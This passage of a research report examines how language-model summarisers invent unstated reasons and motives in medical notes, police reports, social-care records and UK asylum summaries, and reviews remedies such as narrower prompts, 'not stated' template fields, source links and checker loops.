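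Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the audit describes 2024 systems and that newer ones are better. Falk also argues that the errors are nothing new, because "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". The first objection is fair, and the audit can't show how often today's scribes invent things. The second depends on how well doctors review the notes.

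### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Checking notes removes some errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition mostly produces misheard words, which often look odd on the page, whereas an invented reason usually reads well and fits what the doctor knows about medicine.

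According to the same review, omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Invented reasons are also hard to spot. To reject "due to dry cough", the doctor has to remember that Maria never gave a reason, even though the drug and the cough both came up. Doctors have an advantage over most readers of summaries because they were present at the conversation. But their memory protects them less if they read the draft at the end of a long day, and the draft may influence what they remember. Participants in the psychiatric study similarly worried that a scribe's summary could anchor a clinician's reasoning.

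Studies that ask doctors to report errors in their own drafts can't show how often AI scribes invent reasons, because a doctor who believes an invented reason won't report it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for hallucinations and other errors. Asgari and colleagues made checking much easier than it is in a clinic by paying two reviewers per note and using software that highlighted the closest passages in the transcript.

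In Nakano and Imura's study, therapists had to correct every draft before it became final, but the researchers did not measure how many errors remained. No study seems to have measured how often clinicians catch invented causes or motives. Researchers could test this directly by planting a few in draft notes from real consultations, counting how many the doctor misses, and removing those before the notes enter the record.

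Guidelines in Ontario called for doctors to review the notes, but the AI scribes were not required to make them confirm they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended adding such a confirmation. It would show who took responsibility for a note, though a doctor could confirm without reading it closely. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) points out that the auditor's recommendations are meant to improve how the province buys and uses AI, not to curb its adoption.

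### Benefits, and how human notes compare

Careful review takes time, and saving time is the main reason for using a scribe. In Nakano and Imura's study, the median time to complete a discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, including corrections. The therapists timed themselves, and the study compared only 16 summaries from before the change with 22 from after it. Some of the saving came from a program that copied the text into the hospital's form.

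Nakano and Imura also review earlier trials. At Stanford, 48 physicians tried a scribe for three months, and those surveyed before and after reported a lower workload and less burnout. In a clinic in Singapore, a scribe cut documentation time by 15% and doctors made more eye contact with patients, but visits took as long as before. A pilot in two Japanese rehabilitation hospitals found no significant time saving, partly because staff had to edit the drafts. In one simulation cited by *For the record*, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note.

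People make mistakes in notes too. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, and the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues also cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. With their later prompt, the model's notes contained about 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions each, counting minor ones, although the two studies may have counted errors differently.

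*Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) found that models adapted to summarize clinical text hallucinated less often than human experts. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), however, physicians' notes scored higher than a model's for correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

None of these comparisons counted invented reasons separately. The clinicians who wrote notes for Asgari and colleagues also worked from transcripts, so they had no more information about a patient's motives than the model had. A doctor who writes up their own consultation may know things that a transcript lacks, and can ask Maria before she leaves why she stopped taking ramipril.

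## What happens in police, social-care and asylum records?

Language models now help write or summarise police, social-care and asylum records. Nobody can repeat an arrest, a home visit or an escape from another country, so the written account may become the main evidence of why people acted as they did. The clearest case of an invented state of mind comes from UK social work. The main police and asylum cases involve inaccurate records, but the evidence doesn't show whether a model invented anybody's reasons.

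These examples are made up:

| Record | What the source contains | What a model might write | What else fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | an officer shouts "Get back!" and something falls over | "The man advanced, and the officer pushed him away in self-defence" | the officer pushed him first |
| Social-care note | Maria says that she missed two appointments | "Maria missed two appointments because she felt judged" | her shifts at work changed |
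| Asylum summary | soldiers came to a man's village in March, and he left in April | "He fled because of the soldiers" | the police had threatened him over his politics |

The reason in the last row could decide the case. Under the Refugee Convention, a refugee must fear persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Political threats fall under political opinion, but fear of passing soldiers may not be enough.

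### Police reports drafted from sound

Draft One, made by the US body-camera company Axon, writes police reports in four steps:

1. An officer selects a body-camera recording, and the software transcribes the sound.
2. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative. When Axon launched the product in 2024, it used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to 404 Media.
3. The draft includes placeholders in brackets, which the officer has to deal with.
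4. The officer edits the draft and signs off on its accuracy.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that the model does not process the video. The model may therefore have a transcript of the shouting but no evidence of who moved first.

To make up for the missing pictures, police forces encourage officers to describe events aloud as they happen, according to the COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports local policing. The recording then includes the officer's interpretation. If an officer shouts "Stop resisting!" while holding a man's arm, "stop" presupposes that the man was resisting, and a model might write, "The man resisted arrest." He may only have been trying to keep his balance. Someone checking the draft against the transcript would find the word "resisting" and could easily approve the sentence.

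This error is a prediction, as are many of the harms that critics describe. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, warns that police reports are often the only official account of an incident and help determine whether people go to prison. The City of Boulder in Colorado, whose police use Draft One, acknowledges that drafts can contain mistakes and says their quality often depends on the audio. We can learn little from this about invented reasons in particular. EFF argues that Axon designed Draft One so that nobody can meaningfully audit its use. If so, outsiders would also find it hard to learn how often such errors occur.

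Axon promotes Draft One mainly as a way to save time. The company told Police Magazine that US officers can spend up to 40% of their working week, or 15 hours, on what is essentially data entry. Draft One can save only part of that time because officers still have to review and correct every report. The software also prompts officers for missing information. An Axon representative told the magazine that the company wants enough "friction points" for officers to take each step seriously. Prompting the officer is a better way to fill a gap than guessing, provided the officer answers from memory and doesn't just accept any suggestion in the draft.

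### An agent and ChatGPT in Chicago

In November 2025, federal judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents in Chicago for inaccurate reports on their use of force. A two-sentence footnote in her opinion described a body-camera video of an agent using ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), the agent gave the program a short descriptive sentence and several images, then asked it to compile a narrative for a report.

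A sentence and a few images don't contain enough information for a full account of why an agent used force. The images might show where people were standing, but probably not what the agent feared or what anybody intended. When models were asked to write a letter of recommendation from three casual facts, they invented about two in five of their claims. This request is similar, so ChatGPT very likely added something too.

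The footnote does not identify anything that ChatGPT added, however. *LLMs Are an Upgrade to Mediocrity* (Mike the Mad Biologist, 2025) quotes Ellis as writing that this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports", a claim she qualified with "To the extent that agents use ChatGPT". It is documented that an agent used ChatGPT in this way and that footage contradicted agents' reports, but whether ChatGPT caused any of the contradictions remains unknown.

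The agents may well have caused most of these discrepancies. A news report in the AI Incident Database says Ellis found that footage repeatedly undermined the agents' reports, and one video of ChatGPT being used can't explain that pattern. People who use force have an obvious motive to describe it as necessary. This is an argument for software like Draft One, because a draft based on a recording could make it harder for an officer to leave out something that was said. But the officer can still edit the draft, and small edits matter. In the experiments on Mrs Smith's candle, changing the verb changed how much readers blamed her.

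### California's rules on drafts

In 2025, California passed SB 524, a law on AI-written police reports. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a report must name every AI program used and state that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign it to verify that the facts are true, and the police must keep the first draft.

The police must keep that draft for as long as the final report, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage involved. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement.

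EFF supported the law because keeping the first draft lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which came from the computer. That would expose an officer who changed "fell" to "lunged". The draft is less helpful if the model wrote "lunged" and the officer left it alone, because the two versions then match. Finding that error requires comparing the draft with the recording, which a busy defence lawyer may not have time to do. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted by the California State Senate, said that too often "police narratives become the default truth".

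The law applies to California's police forces, so it would not have affected the federal agent in Chicago.

### What social workers reported

Social workers use transcription tools that work much like medical scribes but draft case notes and assessments. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Christian charity CARE, 85 UK local authorities use them for social care.

The best evidence on these tools comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 authorities in England and Scotland during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on social care. One social worker said that a tool had recorded suicidal thoughts when the person had not mentioned any (Social Work Today, *'Biased outputs' and 'hallucinations'*, 2026).

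Having thoughts of suicide is different from intending to act on them, so strictly speaking this is an invented state of mind rather than an invented intention. It could do as much harm, though, because a colleague who read the note might arrange an urgent intervention or start to doubt whether a parent could look after a child. CARE reports that false warnings of this kind have sometimes reached official records. But the evidence is one social worker's account of one summary, and 39 interviews can't show how often this happens.

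Models may also understate what is in the source. LSE researchers found that models describing people's care needs used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women, and were more likely to leave out similar needs in women. A woman could lose support because of such a summary even if every sentence in it were true.

Social workers are supposed to catch all of these errors, but according to CASCAIDr, some spend up to an hour on a draft, while others spend a few minutes before pasting it into the case system. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the institute's finding that social workers accept full responsibility for the tools but differ widely on how reliable the tools are. Those who trust the tools will probably check less. Even a careful reader could miss a sentence like "Maria missed two appointments because she felt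 judged", which stands out less than a false warning of suicide.

People who use the tools see real benefits in them. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* says that many interviewees reported saving time and that the profession is enthusiastic about the tools. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that they could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but also calls for regulation and testing. In November 2026, the UK government published guidance to help more care services use AI, which the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) presents as a way to cut paperwork. Notes written from memory at the end of a day of visits have faults too, and a recording may preserve things that the social worker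 would have forgotten.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office interviews people who claim asylum and produces transcripts that can be 50 pages or longer. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses each transcript for the official who decides the claim. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies the tool's model as GPT-4o. The Home Office has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether it asks the model to explain why the person fled.

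The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. Staff logged 334 cases with the AI tool and 95 without it. With the tool, they took on average 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript.

Specialists read every summary before officials could use it, and withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office doesn't say how many of those contained something invented. It then compared a sample of decisions from the two groups and found them similar in quality. This is reassuring about summaries that a specialist has approved, but it doesn't show what happens when officials also receive the other 9%.

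The user survey, which had 26 replies, is weaker evidence. About 20 respondents (77%) thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and about six (23%) were not fully confident in it.

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. Between April and July, its specialists checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed that too. Open Rights Group objects that 203 is only about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases in that period. How the specialists chose the summaries matters more than the small fraction. A random sample of 203 would put the failure rate between roughly 17% and 28%, but nobody outside the Home Office seems to know whether the sample was random.

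The two tests measured different things, so the rise in the failure rate from 9% to 22% doesn't show that the tool got worse. Under the newer rule, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Leaving out important facts lowers a separate relevance score, which can't make a summary fail. The published figures include 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unexplained. Neither test counted invented reasons, so a summary containing a plausible but invented reason might well have passed both.

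### Do officials read the transcript anyway?

The Home Office's main defence is that a person makes every decision. In an answer published on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, a minister states that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. An official who follows this rule might notice that the man never said why he left his village.

Illingworth finds this hard to reconcile with the time saved, because the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts. The objection is partly persuasive, but officials who already know the outline of a case may also read the whole transcript faster. The greater risk is that they read it with the summary's explanation in mind. No official interviewed in the trial thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence, because few of the misled people in Loftus's experiments could separate what they had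 seen from what they had only read. The trial summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so officials had to search it to check a reason.

Human work on asylum claims also has serious faults. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for interviews and decisions for over two years. The target was for at least 75% to receive one of the top two scores. Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, blamed rushed recruitment and pressure to decide more cases, among other things. Inspectors finished gathering evidence before the summary tool went to all caseworkers, so it can't be responsible for much of the missed targets. But poor interviews could make invented reasons more likely, because if an interviewer forgets to ask why somebody left their country, a model may fill the gap.

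The law on these summaries is unsettled. In *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by Open Rights Group, barristers warned that inaccurate information could become part of the decision and that the safeguards were inadequate. They considered the Home Office's approach likely to be unlawful, partly because data protection law gives people a right to correct personal data. Their opinion is not a court ruling. Johari (2026) makes a related argument that a model reconstructs testimony in new words, while a search tool would only retrieve it. Both sources describe a risk without documenting a case in which a model invented a claimant's reasons.

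Claimants would also struggle to find such a case. Illingworth points out that they can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary, and that the Home Office doesn't tell them it used AI. An inspection might provide some of the missing information. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it plans next year's work.

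### From draft to official fact

An invented reason can seem better supported each time somebody copies it. Here is how that could happen to Maria's missed appointments:

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Recording of the visit | Maria says that she missed the last two appointments |
| The tool's draft | "Maria missed two appointments because she felt judged." |
| Signed case note | the same sentence, under the social worker's name |
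| Assessment for the family court, four months later | "Maria reports feeling judged by professionals." |
| Summary of her file, a year later | "Maria has told professionals that she finds it hard to trust them." |

When a professional signs the draft, the model's guess becomes that professional's record, even though the wording is unchanged. Whoever writes the court assessment then reasonably assumes that Maria gave the reason in the note, and from then on the file presents the guess as her own account. By the last row, a reason for missing two appointments has become a statement about her character.

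Checking each document against the one before it would not reveal the problem. The signed note reasonably supports "Maria reports feeling judged", so an LLM judge given only that note would probably accept the sentence. It is unfaithful only to the recording, which may no longer exist. *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (The Transparency Project, 2026) warns that authorities don't keep the original audio, so social workers who give evidence months later may have trouble vouching for their notes. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) also reports "significant risks" for family justice.

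Maria can ask the council to correct the record, but first she has to find out what it says. Then it is her word against a signed note, and her objection may look like further proof that she distrusts professionals.

Something similar could happen to the man who left his village if an official copies "he fled because of the soldiers" into a refusal letter. At his appeal, he may explain that the police had threatened him over his politics, and a judge who has read the letter could think he has changed his story. His lawyer could at least go back to the interview transcript, which shows that he never gave the soldiers as his reason. Police cases can offer even better evidence. In Chicago, Ellis could compare the agents' reports with footage from their own cameras.

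## What reduces invented reasons?

It is easiest to keep a false motive out of Maria's file before the model writes it. The most promising remedies are instructions that specify exactly what the model should not infer and what it can write instead, whereas a general request for accuracy can backfire. However, researchers have mostly tested remedies on names, numbers or overall faithfulness scores. No published study seems to have counted invented motives in summaries with and without a remedy.

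### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. With some models they compared three prompts. One asked only for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". They checked whether each summary drew a broad conclusion, meaning one that covered a whole category of people or things, used the present tense or recommended an action.

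The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference. The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). These are the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had broad conclusions to begin with:

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple prompt | Broad conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
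| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. They also tried only one wording, on models that are now old. Newer models may have the same tendency, since *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 preferred unqualified general statements for reporting science, while people clearly did not.

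Overgeneralising is a related error that stretches a finding in the source, whereas inventing a reason adds a link the source doesn't contain. Sometimes a summary does both. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the new wording also turns an association into a cause.

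Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word, had a larger effect. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Lowering the temperature may not reduce invented motives in the same way, because at zero the model always picks the most likely word. If "to avoid the vote" is the most likely continuation, the model will write it every time.

### Narrower instructions

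A narrower instruction would be: "Give a reason for somebody's action only if the source states it. Otherwise, write that the source gives no reason." Nobody seems to have tested this on summaries, but two 2026 studies tested something similar.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. Any answer about their mood had to be invented. On an early version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no data cut invention in prose answers from 39% to 4%. Unlike the accuracy prompt, this instruction specifies what to leave out and what to write instead. That may explain the better result, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

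The other study concerns business advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence didn't show that one caused the other. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models avoided making a causal claim in at least 92% of trials. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in 7% to 18%. After Okumura added, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships," they became cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

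The models evidently could recognise the problem when asked about it. But caution was the right answer in all six scenarios, so a model that became cautious about everything after the follow-up would also have scored 100%. A summariser that cautious might delete reasons the source gives.

Some prompts ask for a reason outright. *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, for example, instructed the model to "explain why the patient received the surgery". This is harmless when the record contains the reason, but otherwise it encourages the model to guess. The prompt could include the condition "if the record gives the reason".

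Instructions may also leave too many errors for some uses. The hospitals in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* told their model not to introduce new values or inferences after it had made up average body temperatures. They still considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they displayed the vital signs directly from the record. This works for numbers, but not for a motive like Maria's, which isn't stored in any database field.

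### Templates with a "not stated" option

Usman's main experiment changed only the format of the answer. Models replied in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field.

| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form requiring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
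| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The extra option greatly reduced invented reactions in GPT-5.5. It did little for Sonnet or for most of the open models, which invented reactions in prose too. In another test, software forced five open models to produce a valid form that allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. In about 200 attempts, none of them gave that answer for the crowd's mood.

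The narrow instruction not to infer a mood also stopped working for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, when the form was required. These models invented a mood every time, although this test had only ten trials per model. An organisation that adds a good instruction to its prompt could therefore lose the benefit when it adopts a template.

The type of field also matters. In a second task, Usman gave models customer-support tickets for untranscribed calls. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's feeling from a fixed list and invented one in all 20 trials, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. But in a free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available. If minutes need a field for "Reason for early departure", a text box is therefore safer than a menu, unless the menu includes "not stated".

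These tests used artificial inputs and concern feelings and reactions rather than motives. Scoring a template also requires counting both the fields a model fills that should be empty and the values it leaves out that the source contains, as *ExtractBench* (2026) does for data extraction. If only wrongly filled fields counted, a model that wrote "not stated" everywhere would make no errors.

### Attributing every reason to a speaker

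Another rule is that the model must attribute every reason in a summary to whoever gave it. If Daniel says in the meeting notes that Maria left to avoid the vote, "Daniel said that Maria left to avoid the vote" is faithful whether or not he is right. If nobody in the notes gives a reason, the summary should not include one.

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a similar rule, using prompts that enforce indirect, past-tense reporting. Their experiment didn't include such a prompt, so its effect is unknown. The rule makes summaries longer, and attributions tend to disappear when a model condenses a text again. A model could also misapply the rule. Given only that Daniel criticised Maria, it might write "Daniel said that she had dodged the vote", which invents a statement as well as a motive.

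### Linking each claim to a passage

A model can also link each claim to the passage that supports it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, gives the example of a summary that gets every name right but adds a plausible cause to a reported event. One remedy in the review is to select the passages first and write each sentence only from those. This makes an unsupported cause easier to locate, but the selection may leave out a qualifier.

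Links to the source make checking faster if they are precise. *LAQuer* (2025) traces individual facts to exact words in the source. This made the cited material about a hundred times shorter for two of the three text-generation methods the paper compares. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a pilot study of heart-failure patients, physicians who used summaries with links to the record often reviewed the record faster, with no loss of accuracy.

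A link to a passage doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that models writing research reports frequently drew conclusions that their cited evidence didn't support. Invented reasons are especially likely to pass a quick check. A model could write "Maria left to avoid the vote" and cite one sentence about her departure and another about the vote. Both sentences are relevant and accurate, but neither connects the two events. The person checking has to ask whether the passages together entail the whole claim, including the motive expressed by "to avoid".

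### Marking inferences as inferences

A model can also keep a guess in its summary but label it, so the reader can tell which part came from the model. No study in this report measured whether labels stop readers from believing the guess.

A mild hedge may not be enough. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many overgeneralised conclusions already contained words like "suggests" or "may". The model also has to identify its guesses, and in the MirageBench experiments some models labelled far too few of them.

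Here is the summary of Maria's meeting rewritten under three of these remedies:

| Remedy | Rewritten summary | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Template with "not stated" | Maria left at 3:10, ten minutes before the vote. Reason: not stated. Daniel criticised her the next day. Reason: not stated. | reads like a form |
| Links to passages | Maria left the meeting ten minutes before the vote (sentences 1 and 2), and Daniel criticised her the next day (sentence 3). | leaves the reader to notice that the reasons are missing |
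| Marked inference | Maria left ten minutes before the vote, and Daniel criticised her the next day. Not in the notes: she may have wanted to avoid the vote, or she may have had a train to catch. | still puts the vote in the reader's mind |

### Checking and revising the draft

A system can remove invented reasons from a finished draft by checking each claim against the source and rewriting or deleting whatever the source doesn't support. In *AgenticSum*, the checker returns the exact phrases that lack support.

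Giving the checker a specific question should also help. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a question about whether the summary introduces causal relationships that the source neither states nor logically supports. A checker that has to answer this question is less likely to stop after confirming the names and times.

General self-revision has a weaker record. Yuan and Zhang had GPT-4.1 evaluate its own summaries and revise them until it judged that they needed no more changes. The revised summaries resembled human-written ones more closely, at least when the prompt contained no examples, but summaries from a plain request scored higher on automatic measures of faithfulness. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) reports the best-looking result for a self-check, which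 raised the F1 score from 0.86 to 0.94. However, that test covered only one field, the onset of a patient's symptoms.

Revision can only fix what the checker detects, and it can also damage correct text. Huang warns that a reviser may replace a supported clause while fixing the one next to it. The reviser may also fix too little, for example by deleting "to avoid the vote" but leaving "dodging", which implies the same motive.

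### Listing causes before editing

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *NTS-CoT*, propose a method for news timelines that asks the model about causes directly. It has three stages:

1. The model extracts the event, people, place, date and result from each article, then summarises the article.
2. The system groups summaries of the same event and chooses the most important dates.
3. For each date, the model drafts a summary, lists how the events in the group influenced each other, and edits the draft using that list.

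In the paper's example, the draft reads "Saleh arrives in the United States." The model lists medical treatment as the cause of the arrival, and the edited version reads "Saleh arrives in the United States for medical treatment." If an article gives that reason, the edit restores useful information. But the third stage is mainly meant to prevent omissions, and it doesn't require the model to support each link with a quotation or delete links that have none. If a model were given the notes on Maria's meeting and told to work out how one event influenced another, it could easily list the vote as the cause of her departure and then write that into the summary.

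The published results don't show that the list reduces unsupported links. Without the causal step, scores for overlap with human-written timelines fell by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of the dates didn't change. Three student volunteers preferred the full method to an earlier system for faithfulness in 68% of 217 comparisons, but that result covers all three stages together. Before designing the method, Lyu and colleagues had people check 1,500 summaries of single articles, and the checks found unfaithful content in 28.6% of the summaries. They don't report a similar count for the finished method.

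One of the paper's examples suggests that the method can correct an obvious error but still leave in or add an invented causal link. The earlier system falsely wrote that the US Senate had voted to convict Bill Clinton. The new method correctly reported the acquittal, but added that it was "sparking a media frenzy surrounding the scandal". The human-written timeline printed beside it doesn't mention a frenzy. An article in the collection might, so the claim needs checking.

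A safer version would make the model quote the source text that states each link and discard any link without a quotation. This would keep Saleh's medical treatment if an article gave it as the reason, but remove Maria's motive. The method already needs several model calls per summary, and this would add more computation.

### Weakening the language prior

Context-aware decoding works much like the subtraction described earlier, by favouring words that the source makes more likely. According to *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), researchers had used a score of this kind to reduce hallucination in summaries by 2022, and many later versions adjust its strength automatically.

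This should help with details absent from the source, such as an invented first name. But it could make some invented reasons more likely. Once the model has written "Maria left to avoid the", the method promotes "vote" because the notes mention a vote. To avoid inventing a motive, the model has to end the sentence before "to", as in the earlier example.

The tests don't show whether decoding methods reduce invented reasons. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) tried a related method on news summaries with three small open models, but it measured overlap with reference summaries, similarity of meaning and general factual consistency, not invented reasons specifically. Decoding methods also require access to the model's probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot usually don't have, and often a second computation for every word.

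### Training on faithful and unfaithful summaries

Developers can also train a model to prefer the more faithful of two summaries, which can raise consistency scores, as the earlier experiment with several automatic measures showed. The result depends on how the unfaithful examples differ from the faithful ones. *TrueBrief* (2026), which trains small models, makes its unfaithful examples by altering facts such as names and adding unsupported information to sentences. It reports that inserting errors carelessly weakens the training, because the model may learn the preferred summary's style instead of its faithfulness.

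For invented reasons, the two summaries should therefore be nearly identical, such as "Maria left before the vote" and "Maria left to avoid the vote". Some training sources would also need to state a motive, with the summary that includes it marked as better. Otherwise the model could learn to delete every purpose clause. No published experiment seems to have used such pairs.

Usman's results give indirect evidence that training matters. The smallest of the three Claude models refused to fill in the impossible form, the middle one usually invented a reaction, and the largest mostly refused, so size alone can't explain the difference. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic did differently for each model.

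### What summaries lose

Suppressing inference has drawbacks that a faithfulness score can hide. If a summary makes ten claims and two are unsupported, deleting those two along with four supported ones raises its score from 80% to 100% but removes half of the supported claims.

When given the required form, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided inventing reactions only by writing prose instead, which would crash most software expecting a completed form. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes handled untranscribed calls better, by returning a short machine-readable statement that the data were insufficient. In the main experiment, only the combination of a frontier model and the "insufficient evidence" option produced no inventions and no broken forms.

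Summaries that stay close to the source can also leave out content without being more faithful. Yuan and Zhang had people rate summaries from 1 to 5. In one method, GPT-4.1 first picked out important sentences and then wrote only with their help, while GPT-5 received a plain request.

| | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sentences picked first | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 |
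| GPT-5, plain request | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 |

The two rows use different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the method. But they show that a short summary built from source sentences can still mislead, for example by leaving out a step or a condition.

In that study, the trade-off between faithfulness and resemblance to human-written summaries held across 12 approaches (correlation −0.69). There is a similar trade-off in decoding. When Dong and colleagues weakened the prior, overlap with the journalists' summaries fell by 0.5 points out of 100 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and by 1.8 points on XSum. Some of that apparent loss may be an improvement, because the journalists' sentences in XSum often include information that isn't in their articles, and a model that stops adding such information will match them less closely.
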